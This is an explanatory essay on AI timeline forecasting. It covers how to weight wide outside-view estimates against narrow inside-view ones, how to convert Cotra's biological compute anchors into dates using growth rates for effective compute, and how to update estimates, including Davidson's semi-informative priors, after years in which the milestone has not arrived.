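# Weighing a wide-uncertainty outside-view estimate against other methods in AI timeline forecasts

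## The estimates to be combined and what a weight means

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the work of a software engineer or changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters compare AI with biological evolution or earlier inventions, others extend trends in computing power or test scores, and others poll experts. The resulting dates differ. The uncertainty around them often differs even more, which makes the estimates awkward to combine.

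Suppose one method gives an estimate of about 20 years, with a range of 4 to 100, and another gives about 5 years, with a range of 2.5 to 10. A forecaster who needs a single answer has to decide how much each should count. One reaction is to give the 20-year estimate less weight because its range rules out very little. Another is to give it more, because nobody really knows the answer and the 5-year estimate may be narrow only because its makers left out most of what could go wrong. Both reactions have some merit. The choice is hard partly because people use "weight" to mean several things, and the two reactions concern different meanings.

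### Timeline distributions and anchors

A timeline distribution gives a probability for each possible arrival date of a stated milestone and for its never arriving. The median is the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well calibrated, 80% of them will contain the actual date, with the misses split about evenly between too early and too late.

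Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, collected ten such distributions in a 2023 review. One came from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which put the chance of transformative AI at 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Another came from Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", a model that treats the history of AI research as a run of failed trials and asks how likely the next trial is to succeed. Its figures for the same years were 6%, 11% and 20%. So the two models nearly agreed about 2030 and disagreed enormously about everything after it. (Epoch also warned that the forecasts did not all define the milestone in the same way. Strictly, only distributions for the same event can be combined.)

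Much of the width in Cotra's model comes from its anchors, which are quantities that a forecaster takes as guides to what the milestone requires. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra used biological quantities to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. Her evolution anchor is the computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report gives medians of about 10^28 operations for the lifetime anchor and 10^41 for the evolution anchor. These medians are thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, and each has a broad distribution around it. The full range runs from 10^24 operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10^52 at the high end of the evolution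 anchor.

### Inside views and outside views

Forecasters usually sort their methods into inside views and outside views, terms that come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he came to the distinction. In the 1970s he led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. The team's book took eight years.

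The team's guesses were an inside view, based on the plan and the chapters already written. Fox's figures were an outside view, based on a class of similar cases. As a timeline distribution, his answer puts 60% on seven to ten years and 40% on never, so its 80% interval has no upper end. The team's narrow range still did far worse. It was also narrow for a poor reason, since it measured agreement among people who had all been looking at the same plan.

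Kahneman calls the eight years a fluke and bases his argument instead on the general point that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), his earlier paper with Dan Lovallo, describes how people who take the inside view forecast too optimistically because they anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

All of this depends on having a good reference class, and there are no past arrivals of advanced AI to count. People therefore usually use "outside view" more loosely in AI forecasting, and they disagree about what qualifies. Epoch AI classed Cotra's model as an inside view. It defines inside-view models as those that use fairly detailed data on things like computing power and algorithmic progress, and outside-view models as those that use big-picture base rates. But the forecaster Nuño Sempere described the same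 model's evolution anchor as "particularly forceful as an 'outside view'" in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*.

Both labels are defensible because Epoch was labelling the whole model, which includes trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending, while Sempere was labelling one comparison with nature inside it. Cotra made a similar distinction within her own report when she considered lowering the evolution anchor because of "inside-view considerations" about how engineers might improve on natural selection, but decided against it.

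Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argued that forecasters should stop using the phrase "outside view" and name the actual method each time. The post, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, lists things he had heard people call an outside view, including reference classes, trend extrapolation, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys, correcting for a suspected bias, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. A second list covers "inside view", and Cotra's model is on both. Kokotajlo's main complaint is that reference-class forecasting has earned a good reputation, and the other items on the list benefit from it because they share the name. He guesses, from remembered conversations rather than a count, that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class.

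He also objects to a common way of combining estimates. Many people, he writes, think they should take some outside views and some inside views and add them up with weights chosen by intuition. He denies that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, recommends this or that the tournaments support it. Tetlock does recommend something fairly similar, which is to start from a reference class and adjust. But the two methods are similar only if the starting point really is a reference class, and in AI forecasting it often isn't.

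The phrase "outside view" is probably too common to drop, and it does no harm if it is defined plainly. An outside view is an estimate from a reference class or another broad external comparison. An inside view is an estimate from a model of the particular case, such as a trend in computing power or in the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Neither label should be a reason to give an estimate weight. The evolution anchor, for example, rests on a single case, which makes it an analogy rather than a reference class. It may still be a good guide, but a forecaster has to argue for it on its merits.

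### Estimates A and B

Two invented estimates illustrate the arithmetic. Both are of the number of years from the end of 2026 to the same milestone. Estimate A is a wide outside view, with a median of 20 years and an 80% interval of 4 to 100 years. Estimate B is a narrow inside view, with a median of 5 years and an 80% interval of 2.5 to 10 years.

Both are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the number of years follows the ordinary bell curve. Errors then come as factors: under A, the milestone is as likely to take more than five times the median as less than a fifth of it. For B the factor is two. The standard deviation follows from the interval, because the 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle. In natural logarithms:

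- A: ln(100/20) / 1.2816 = 1.256
- B: ln(10/5) / 1.2816 = 0.541

| | Estimate A | Estimate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 20 years (end of 2046) | 5 years (end of 2031) |
| 80% interval | 4 to 100 years | 2.5 to 10 years |
| Standard deviation of the natural log | 1.256 | 0.541 |
| Mean | 44 years | 5.8 years |
| Chance of arrival within 1 year | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 29% | 90% |
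| Chance of more than 20 years | 50% | 0.5% |

The mean of A is more than twice its median because a small chance that arrival takes several centuries pulls the average up, so the median is the better measure of the centre. Arrival within a single year is about six times as probable under A as under B, although A's median is four times as late, because A is spread widely toward early dates as well as late ones.

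The lognormal distribution is an important simplification because it assigns no probability to "never". That probability can be large in a real reference class, as with Fox's 40%.

Among the published models, wide estimates tend to give later dates than narrow ones. Epoch AI found that the inside-view models in its review gave earlier dates than the outside-view ones, largely because the outside-view models had much heavier tails, with substantial probability on dates several centuries away. Epoch interpreted those tails as representing futures in which AI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. A forecaster who gives an estimate less weight because it is wide is therefore usually also moving the forecast earlier, whether or not they intend to.

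### Three things that "weight" can mean

The word "weight" has long been ambiguous in statistics. The standard way to combine probabilities is a linear pool, which is a weighted average, and by 1990 *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway) was reviewing several rival interpretations of the weights. Philosophers have mostly taken the weight as given, treating it as a measure of something like trust in an expert. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* calls this odd because pooling combines beliefs, so trust should be expressible as a belief too.

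In timeline forecasting, the most natural meaning of a weight is the probability that a method's assumptions are right. Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that the computation required is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be "essentially accurate", but cautioned readers not to take the answers as exact credences.

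A weight of this kind depends heavily on the exact claim. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% as a description of what training would require, but put the chance that an evolution-sized amount of computation would be enough at about 90%. The weight also doesn't measure the width of a method's estimate, because a method's assumptions can be very probably right and still not settle enough to give a narrow one.

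A forecaster may instead mean how far a method pulls the combined median towards its own, or how much of the probability in the tails (very early or very late arrival) comes from that method.

An estimate with a small weight can barely change the combined median yet supply most of the probability of a long wait. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that B's assumptions are right and a 20% chance that A's are, and averages the two distributions with those weights. The combined median is 5.6 years, only about seven months later than B's own. But the chance of waiting more than 20 years rises from 0.5% on B alone to 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.5%, or about 10.4%. A supplies 96% of that probability, and including it moves the 90th percentile from 10 years to about 21.

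Working forecasters make similar adjustments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a detailed simulation of how AI might automate AI research, and two of its developers adjusted its output by judgment. Eli Lifland, worried mainly about undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo left his median unchanged and widened both tails, giving a 9% chance of very rapid change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050. Both put most of their allowance for what the model might have missed into the tails, and neither used a formula to average in a second estimate.

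People who want to discount A for being vague are usually thinking about the median, where a wide estimate adds little information anyway, while those who want to keep it are usually thinking about the late dates, where A may supply nearly all the probability. They could agree on the 20% weight and still believe they disagree. That weight has these effects only in a weighted average of probabilities. With a different combining rule, the same weight would move the median and the tails by quite different amounts.

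## Converting a compute estimate into a range of dates

Forecasters cannot directly average an estimate of 10^35 operations with an estimate of five years. Trend models and expert panels usually produce estimates in years, so forecasters convert compute estimates into years too. This requires a growth rate for compute, and an error in that rate can distort the forecast as much as an error in the anchors.

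The forecasts being compared must also use the same milestone. Cotra's model estimates when an AI project could first obtain the computation needed to train a transformative model, as Epoch AI's illustrated guide explains. After that, someone still has to train the model, and the world takes time to change. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, notes that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the hardest tasks, which may prove prohibitively difficult. A forecaster who compares Cotra's dates with an estimate of arrival should therefore add a lag to them. Two extra years would lengthen Estimate B's median by 40%, but would hardly change a 40-year estimate.

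### The conversion formula

The unit is effective compute. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines it as software multiplied by physical compute. If better algorithms let a developer train a system with a tenth of the operations it would have needed in 2020, each operation now counts as ten 2020 operations. Multiplying growth factors is the same as adding orders of magnitude, so hardware growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and software growth of 0.4 make 1.0 together. The wait is then:

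years left = (log10 of required compute − log10 of effective compute available now) / growth in orders of magnitude a year

The second term, the starting point, is the easiest to get wrong. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster has to multiply Grok 4's figure by five years of software gains before subtracting. If software improved threefold each year, the gain is 243-fold and the starting point is about 10^29.1 operations. If it improved tenfold each year, the starting point is 10^31.7.

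One of Cotra's middle anchors, which scales up from the brain's processing power, is centred on about 3 × 10^34 operations. The gap to it is 5.4 orders of magnitude at the slower rate of software growth and 2.8 at the faster rate. Software growth therefore enters the formula twice, because a faster rate means developers have already come further and will cover the rest sooner. The lifetime anchor is at about 10^28 operations, so the gap is negative at either rate, and a forecaster has to remove the compute levels that developers have already reached.

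### Ten orders of magnitude at different speeds

Suppose the gap is ten orders of magnitude and growth is constant.

| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years to cover ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5x a year | 0.40 | 25 |
| 3.6x a year | 0.56 | 18 |
| 10.7x a year | 1.03 | 9.7 |
| 50x a year | 1.70 | 5.9 |

The two middle rates come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. He gives 3.6x as the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and 10.7x as the actual growth. The 3.6x looks like a mistake, because he also gives it as the observed growth of physical compute alone. Cotra's published inputs imply growth of about 2.5x a year from 2025 on. Epoch AI's guide lists these inputs as algorithmic efficiency doubling every two to three years, the price of computation halving every 2.5 years, and spending doubling every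 two years. The 50x rate combines central estimates from 2026, discussed below.

An anchor that is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude could therefore spread over 25 years or over six, depending on how fast compute grows. When growth is fast, even a very vague anchor can imply a fairly narrow range of dates, which matters when people call an anchor too vague to be useful.

If growth varies, the forecaster adds up each year's growth in orders of magnitude until the total reaches the gap. Suppose the gap is ten orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows 10.7x a year for five years and then only doubles each year, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude. The first five years cover 5.1 orders of magnitude and the remaining 4.9 take 16 years, so closing the gap takes about 21 years, compared with 9.7 if growth stayed at 10.7x.

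A gap of five orders of magnitude would close in 4.9 years with or without the slowdown, because the slowdown begins just after that. If the forecaster's interval for the gap runs from five to ten orders of magnitude, the slowdown leaves the early end of the date range unchanged and moves the late end more than eleven years later. Any slowdown that begins some years from now has this lopsided effect, since it can't delay what happens before it begins.

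Cotra's model included slowdowns of this sort. She assumed that the price of computation would stop falling after six orders of magnitude, and that spending on one training run would never exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She also capped algorithmic progress at a different level for each anchor. These limits have little effect on the low anchors but a large effect on the evolution anchor.

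### The growth error in the biological-anchors forecast

Alexander takes his comparison from a report card that John Crox published in 2025 on a model Davidson had released two years earlier. Davidson's model extended Cotra's by letting AI speed up AI research. Crox checked the inputs against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and found that both forecasters had been close on how fast spending would rise and how fast computation would get cheaper. They made a smaller error by ignoring the lengthening of training runs and a big one by underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year. In Epoch's data, it was about 200% a year, or a tripling.

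Cotra had acknowledged that she had researched this part least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing 68% a year. She lowered this rate to about 30%, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained yet. On a logarithmic scale, this reduction accounts for about a third of her error and the choice of source for the rest. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, such as matching a 2012 image classifier, because researchers have already found most of the savings.

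With Cotra's other inputs unchanged, replacing 30% with 200% cuts the time needed to gain ten orders of magnitude from about 25 years to 13. So Alexander seems right that fixing this one number would have brought her forecast close to present opinion. He also observes that the choice of anchors mattered much less. Dropping all but the human brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the high and low anchors cancel. That holds only for the centre of the forecast, since the high anchors still supply the late tail.

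The other piece of retrospective evidence is weaker than it first appears. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch's numbers, but Crox changed two inputs, so growth doesn't explain the whole revision. The new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the required effective compute from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate somewhere between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes the model gave late 2028, and his three scenarios, some with slowing growth, ran from 2026 to 2035.

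Crox himself called the second change more debatable. It is a new judgment about the compute requirement, so the rerun supports only a growth correction of about six years. Nobody can check the 2030 date yet. Alexander likes it because it matches what people in the field now expect, but many of them have seen the same data.

### Hobbhahn's objection to fixed growth rates

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident. The model used a broad distribution for the compute required, but Hobbhahn, as quoted by Alexander, said it treated variables such as the halving time of compute prices as "static singular values". He wanted these variables to have distributions that could change over time.

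Karnofsky describes the same model as including uncertainty in all its parameters. The two accounts may be compatible, because Cotra gave readers tools for trying other growth rates. But her headline probabilities came from the fixed rates, not from averaging over the alternatives. Those probabilities included less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the present median.

Alexander thinks distributions would have exposed growth as a crucial input and left more room for early dates. He is probably right, but that depends on where the distributions would have come from. Cotra's second source, a study of progress in six fields, suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months, or growth of 26% to 90% a year. A distribution built from Cotra's two sources would have been much wider than a fixed 30%, but 200% would still have been far out in its tail. Hobbhahn's method corrects for the uncertainty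 that a forecaster knows about, but the data here were also about the wrong kind of task, so a wider interval around them would have helped only partly.

### How fast effective compute is growing now

The estimate of physical compute growth is fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x.

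The rate of software progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all between about 3x and 4x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and measures how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Its central estimate is 6x a year, but its estimates for three model families range from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

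At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute yet used to reach each level of capability. Matching a level that someone else has reached may well be easier than pushing the frontier forward, so the 60× figure is a doubtful guide to how fast the compute needed for the first transformative model is falling.

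Anson Ho reviewed this literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which gives his own views rather than the organisation's. His best guess is that progress, including post-training (the training developers do after the initial run), is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He says these numbers might change from day to day, which seems fair given how little data there is. Outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used, and benchmarks saturate too fast to support a long trend. Ho is also unsure whether progress was this fast before the recent rise of post-training, which is a reason for caution about applying 10x a year back to 2020.

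Multiplying Ho's 10x by Epoch's 5x gives the 50x in the table above. Ten orders of magnitude take about 10 years at the slow end of Ho's interval and about 4 at the fast end. But the multiplication may overstate growth, because some software gains depend on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older and newer algorithms in experiments at different scales. It attributes 72% of the gain measured at 2023 compute levels (on a log scale) to a single change, replacing an older type of network called the LSTM with the transformer, which underlies today's language models.

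The transformer's advantage also grows with scale. In the comparison Ho reproduces, it is 6.3x at 10^15 operations and 26x at 3 × 10^16. Part of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from running one old invention on ever more hardware, and that part would slow down if hardware growth slowed.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the conclusions about modern systems extrapolate five orders of magnitude beyond that. Ho also notes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

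Hardware growth may slow in any case. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If the largest training runs keep growing at 5x a year while supply grows at 2.5x, each year's largest run needs roughly twice the previous run's share of the world's AI chips. That can go on for a while, because a single run uses a small part of the total, but not for decades. Epoch expects present trends to last through 2030. A forecaster can reasonably use the recent rate for the next few years but should be much less willing to use it for the 2040s.

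### Carrying the growth rate through by simulation

Simulation is the simplest way to include all this. The forecaster draws a required compute level at random from the anchor's distribution, draws a growth rate from its own distribution, and adds up growth year by year until the total reaches the requirement. The forecaster records how many years this took and repeats the process several thousand times. The recorded numbers of years approximate a timeline distribution.

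Suppose the gap follows a bell curve with a median of 10 orders of magnitude and an 80% interval of 6 to 14. Suppose growth also follows a bell curve, with a median of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year and an 80% interval of about 1.0 to 2.4, which comes from combining Ho's interval for software with Epoch's for hardware.

| What is uncertain | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
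| The gap only | 3.5 years | 5.9 years | 8.2 years |
| Growth only | 4.2 years | 5.9 years | 10.0 years |
| Both | 3.2 years | 5.9 years | 11.0 years |
| Both, with a 50% chance that growth falls to 0.3 after five years | 3.2 years | 6.6 years | 22 years |

The first row shows the result with fixed growth rates. Its interval is symmetrical around the median because dividing a bell curve by a constant keeps it symmetrical. Uncertainty about growth makes the interval lopsided, since halving the growth rate lengthens the median wait by 5.9 years, while doubling the rate shortens it by only 2.9. Between the first row and the third, the early end of the interval moves by about four months and the late end by almost three years.

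The possible slowdown matters most, doubling the 90th percentile and moving the median by about eight months. The 50% chance of a slowdown is invented, and a forecaster who thought one unlikely would get a much shorter tail. But the late end of a converted compute estimate depends heavily on this probability, even if it is left unstated, and a forecaster who uses a constant growth rate is in effect setting it to zero.

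The simulation should also correlate its draws. Software growth affects the starting point as well as the speed when the starting point is estimated from past progress, so a run that draws slow software growth should usually start further back too. And if software gains depend on scale, slow hardware growth should usually come with slow software growth. A simulation that draws these quantities independently will produce too few runs in which everything is slow, and its 90th percentile will be too early.

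## Updating a wide estimate on what has not happened yet

A forecast made in 2020 gave some probability to every year since then. If the milestone still hasn't arrived at the end of 2026, anyone still using the forecast has to set the probability of those years to zero and scale up the rest so that it sums to one. Suppose the forecast gave 10% to arrival by the end of 2026 and 45% to arrival between 2027 and 2050. The updated probability of arrival between 2027 and 2050 is 45/90, or 50%.

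This step, called conditioning on non-arrival, cuts off the early end of a distribution. It also changes the weights when there are several estimates, which is easier to forget. A method that put a lot of probability on the years that have passed did worse than one that put little there, so it should get less weight.

### Removing compute levels that have already failed

Cotra conditioned on levels of computation instead of years. Some of her anchors, above all the lifetime anchor, gave meaningful probability to a transformative model needing no more computation than developers had already used. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10^23 operations and cost about $1 million. It did not produce a transformative model, so she set the probability that such a model requires less than 10^23 operations to about zero.

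She also reduced the probability of requirements somewhat above that level. She argued that AI companies could have paid for much larger runs, and would have if they had expected them to produce a transformative model. This evidence gets weaker as runs get more expensive, and she assumed that it no longer counted at 10^27 operations. Between that level and 10^27, she interpolated on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of 10^25 kept about half its probability. She then rescaled each anchor's distribution to sum to one.

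The truncation removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from about 10^27 operations to about 10^28. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor, which assumes a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes. The other anchors each lost less than 5%. The heights of her curves don't show these losses, because the plotting software gives every curve the same area, so a curve with its low end cut off gets taller.

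An anchor loses the probability it gave to something that didn't happen, and by Bayes' rule the forecaster should multiply the anchor's weight by the share that survives. If the lifetime, short-horizon and evolution anchors started with a third each, the surviving shares of 0.7, 0.9 and roughly 1 would change the weights to 27%, 35% and 38%.

Cotra made this adjustment by judgment when she set her final weights. She described the argument as almost a factor-of-two update against the lifetime anchor. Her own truncation supports a smaller update, since a loss of 30% is a factor of only 1.4. But she had other reasons to doubt that anchor, such as that AI systems need far more examples than a human learner, and these probably explain most of the low weight she gave it.

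By 2026 the cutoff should be much higher. Grok 4's training run was equivalent to between 10^29.1 and 10^31.7 operations with 2020 algorithms, depending on how fast software has improved, and it did not produce a transformative model either. More than half of the probability Cotra left in the lifetime anchor is now below that range. The short-horizon anchor's median is about 10^31, so it loses more than half of its probability only if software progress was near the fast end. The evolution anchor is far above the range and loses almost nothing. Conditioning therefore moves weight towards the anchors that imply later dates. But fast software progress would also let us reach those anchors sooner, so it doesn't necessarily make the whole forecast later, even though it counts against the low anchors.

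The new cut should also be more gradual than the old one near the compute of the largest training run. Cotra defined the requirement as the amount of computation with which researchers could succeed after roughly two to five years of trying. Developers have had that long to work with 2021 levels of compute, but not with the amount used to train Grok 4, so requirements just below the largest run's compute should keep some of their probability.

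Her argument about companies that could have spent more has weakened too. In 2020 she used it to extend the evidence four orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run. Developers have since been raising training compute about fivefold a year, so the absence of a larger run now suggests that they can't build one yet, not that they expect nothing from it. A forecaster who applied her whole procedure at the 2026 frontier would therefore remove too much probability.

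### Counting years of failure with Laplace's rule

An estimate from a reference class has no compute levels to rule out, but forecasters can still update it on how long people have tried without success. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and knew only how much had gone into AI research and that it had not yet succeeded. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

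He started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of N days. Laplace's answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If each year of AI research is a trial and all N trials so far have failed, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

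Davidson thought this was much too high. By the same rule, the founders of the field would have had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Replacing one-year trials with two-year trials lowers the ten-year figure to 83%, while using monthly trials raises it to 99%.

His remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial, f, instead of accepting Laplace's one half. The imaginary record then contains one success in 1/f trials. After n real failures, the chance on the next trial is:

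1 / (n + 1/f)

With f = 1/300 and 70 failed years by the end of 2026, the chance of arrival in 2027 is 1/370. The chance of ten more failed years is (369/370) × (370/371) × … × (378/379), which cancels to 369/379. That leaves a 2.6% chance of arrival within ten years.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2027 | Chance from 2027 to 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
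| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure have lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 0.33% to 0.27% for f = 1/300, compared with a fall from 50% to 1.4% under Laplace's rule. So someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely soon must have thought so from the start, and can't use the decades of failure to justify a really low figure. Davidson regards this as one of the main results of his report.

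The distribution is also extremely wide. At the end of 2026, its median wait is 369 years, with an 80% interval of 41 to about 3,300 years. Each further year without success adds a year to the median wait.

Almost everything depends on f, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson used four reference classes. The one he considered most relevant consists of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and then lowered his estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. A conservative reading gave him 1/300, equivalent to a 25% chance of success within a century. Mathematical conjectures, for which he had the best data and the weakest analogy, gave about 1/170. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. (Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors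 over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide, gives his best guess for f as 4%. This looks like a slip, since 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from f = 1/300.)

Davidson argues that the method doesn't require belief in literal trials, because each choice of inputs amounts to a distribution over the total effort AGI will take. Choosing a first-trial probability of f = 1/300, for example, means expecting an even chance of success within 299 years. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the guide objected that there is no clear-cut "first trial", that its probability makes no sense, and that the method is therefore useless. That seems too strong, but the reader is right that the formula can't make f any better founded than the analogies behind it.

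### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

A calendar year is a poor measure of effort when the field is growing quickly. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. He adjusted f so that a field growing at an ordinary rate (4.3% a year, from American research data) would get the same answer as with calendar years. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so it completed trials faster and its chance of success went up. To convert researcher-years to compute, he assumed in his central case that five doublings of compute are about equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years.

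His results for 2036 started from 2020, so they need updating. The last column below applies his central inputs to the ten years after 2026, taking Grok 4 as the largest training run so far.

| What counts as a trial | Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020 | Updated chance from 2027 to 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 4% (range 1% to 10%) | 2.6% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 8% (2% to 15%) | 5%, if growth stays at 11% a year |
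| 1% more compute in the largest run | 13% (2% to 22%) | 8% if compute grows 2.5x a year, 13% if it grows 5x |

Applying the same arithmetic to his central inputs gives his published figures for 2036 to within about a percentage point, except for the 13% in the middle column, which differs because it also includes some versions that start counting much later than 1956. He averaged over the three kinds of trial and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, which gave an overall estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

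The compute row has become outdated fastest. In his conservative scenario, the largest training run would grow about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. By 2025, Grok 4 had used about 1,700 times as much computation as GPT-3, his 2020 starting point. Developers had completed nearly all of that scenario's trials in a third of the time, without producing AGI. Those extra failures lower the estimate, but continued fast growth would add so many trials that the chance of AGI within ten years remains several times the calendar figure.

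This row is also the most speculative. The five-to-one ratio comes from a single comparison of image-recognition systems, in which algorithms became 44 times as efficient over seven years. If research matters twice as much relative to compute, the updated range drops from 8–13% to 5–8%. Even so, the choice of what to count changes the estimate more than the whole record of failure does when f is 1/300.

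### Estimates A and B after years without arrival

The running example shows how non-arrival changes the weights. Both estimates start at the end of 2026, so there is nothing to update on yet. Suppose a forecaster gives them equal weight and then waits. After t years without arrival, A's new weight is:

A's old weight × A's chance of waiting more than t years / (the same product for A + the same product for B)

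The chance of no arrival within five years is 86.5% under A and 50% under B, so after five years without arrival, A's weight is 0.865 / (0.865 + 0.5), or 63%.

| Years without arrival | Chance under A | Chance under B | Weight of A | Median further wait, A | Median further wait, B | Median further wait, weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 20 years | 5 years | 7.6 years |
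| 2 | 97% | 95% | 50% | 19 years | 3.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 5 | 87% | 50% | 63% | 20 years | 2.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 71% | 10% | 88% | 22 years | 2.2 years | 17 years |

The weights barely change in the first two years, because neither estimate gave much probability to arrival that soon. Between the fifth year and the tenth, B becomes hard to believe. Its shape hardly changes, and a forecaster who kept B and only removed the years already past would still expect the milestone to be about two years away. The weighted average gets much later mainly because weight moves from B to A.

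Arrival can favour B more strongly than waiting favours A. If the milestone came exactly five years in, we would compare the probabilities the estimates gave to that moment, about 15% a year for B and 3.5% a year for A. That favours B by about 4 to 1, whereas five years without arrival favour A by only 1.7 to 1. The arrival would be a reason to trust B's method more on the next milestone.

Davidson applied the same update to different values of f. If 1/100 and 1/1000 had equal weight in 1956, their weights were 39% and 61% in 2020 and have barely changed by 2026. The weight on "never" also grows each year without AGI, because AGI is certain not to arrive if it is impossible. If "never" started at 20%, with the rest on f = 1/300, its weight was 23% by 2020.

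The forecaster should apply this update only once. Davidson points out that the starting weights should not already reflect the failures. Someone who gives the lifetime anchor a low weight in 2026 because it plainly hasn't worked has already done the update informally. If they then multiply that weight by the surviving share, they count the same evidence twice.

### Evidence of progress before arrival

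All these calculations use only the fact that the milestone has not arrived. A forecaster usually knows much more, and the other evidence can shift the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose that five years pass without arrival, but AI systems reach an intermediate goal in that time. Given no arrival, the goal had a 90% chance under B's trend model and a 30% chance under A's reference class. The forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the two facts under each model: 0.865 × 0.3 = 0.26 for A and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for B. A's weight is then 37%, instead of the 63% it would have from the milestone's absence alone. Any evidence more than 1.7 times as probable under B as under A would put B ahead.

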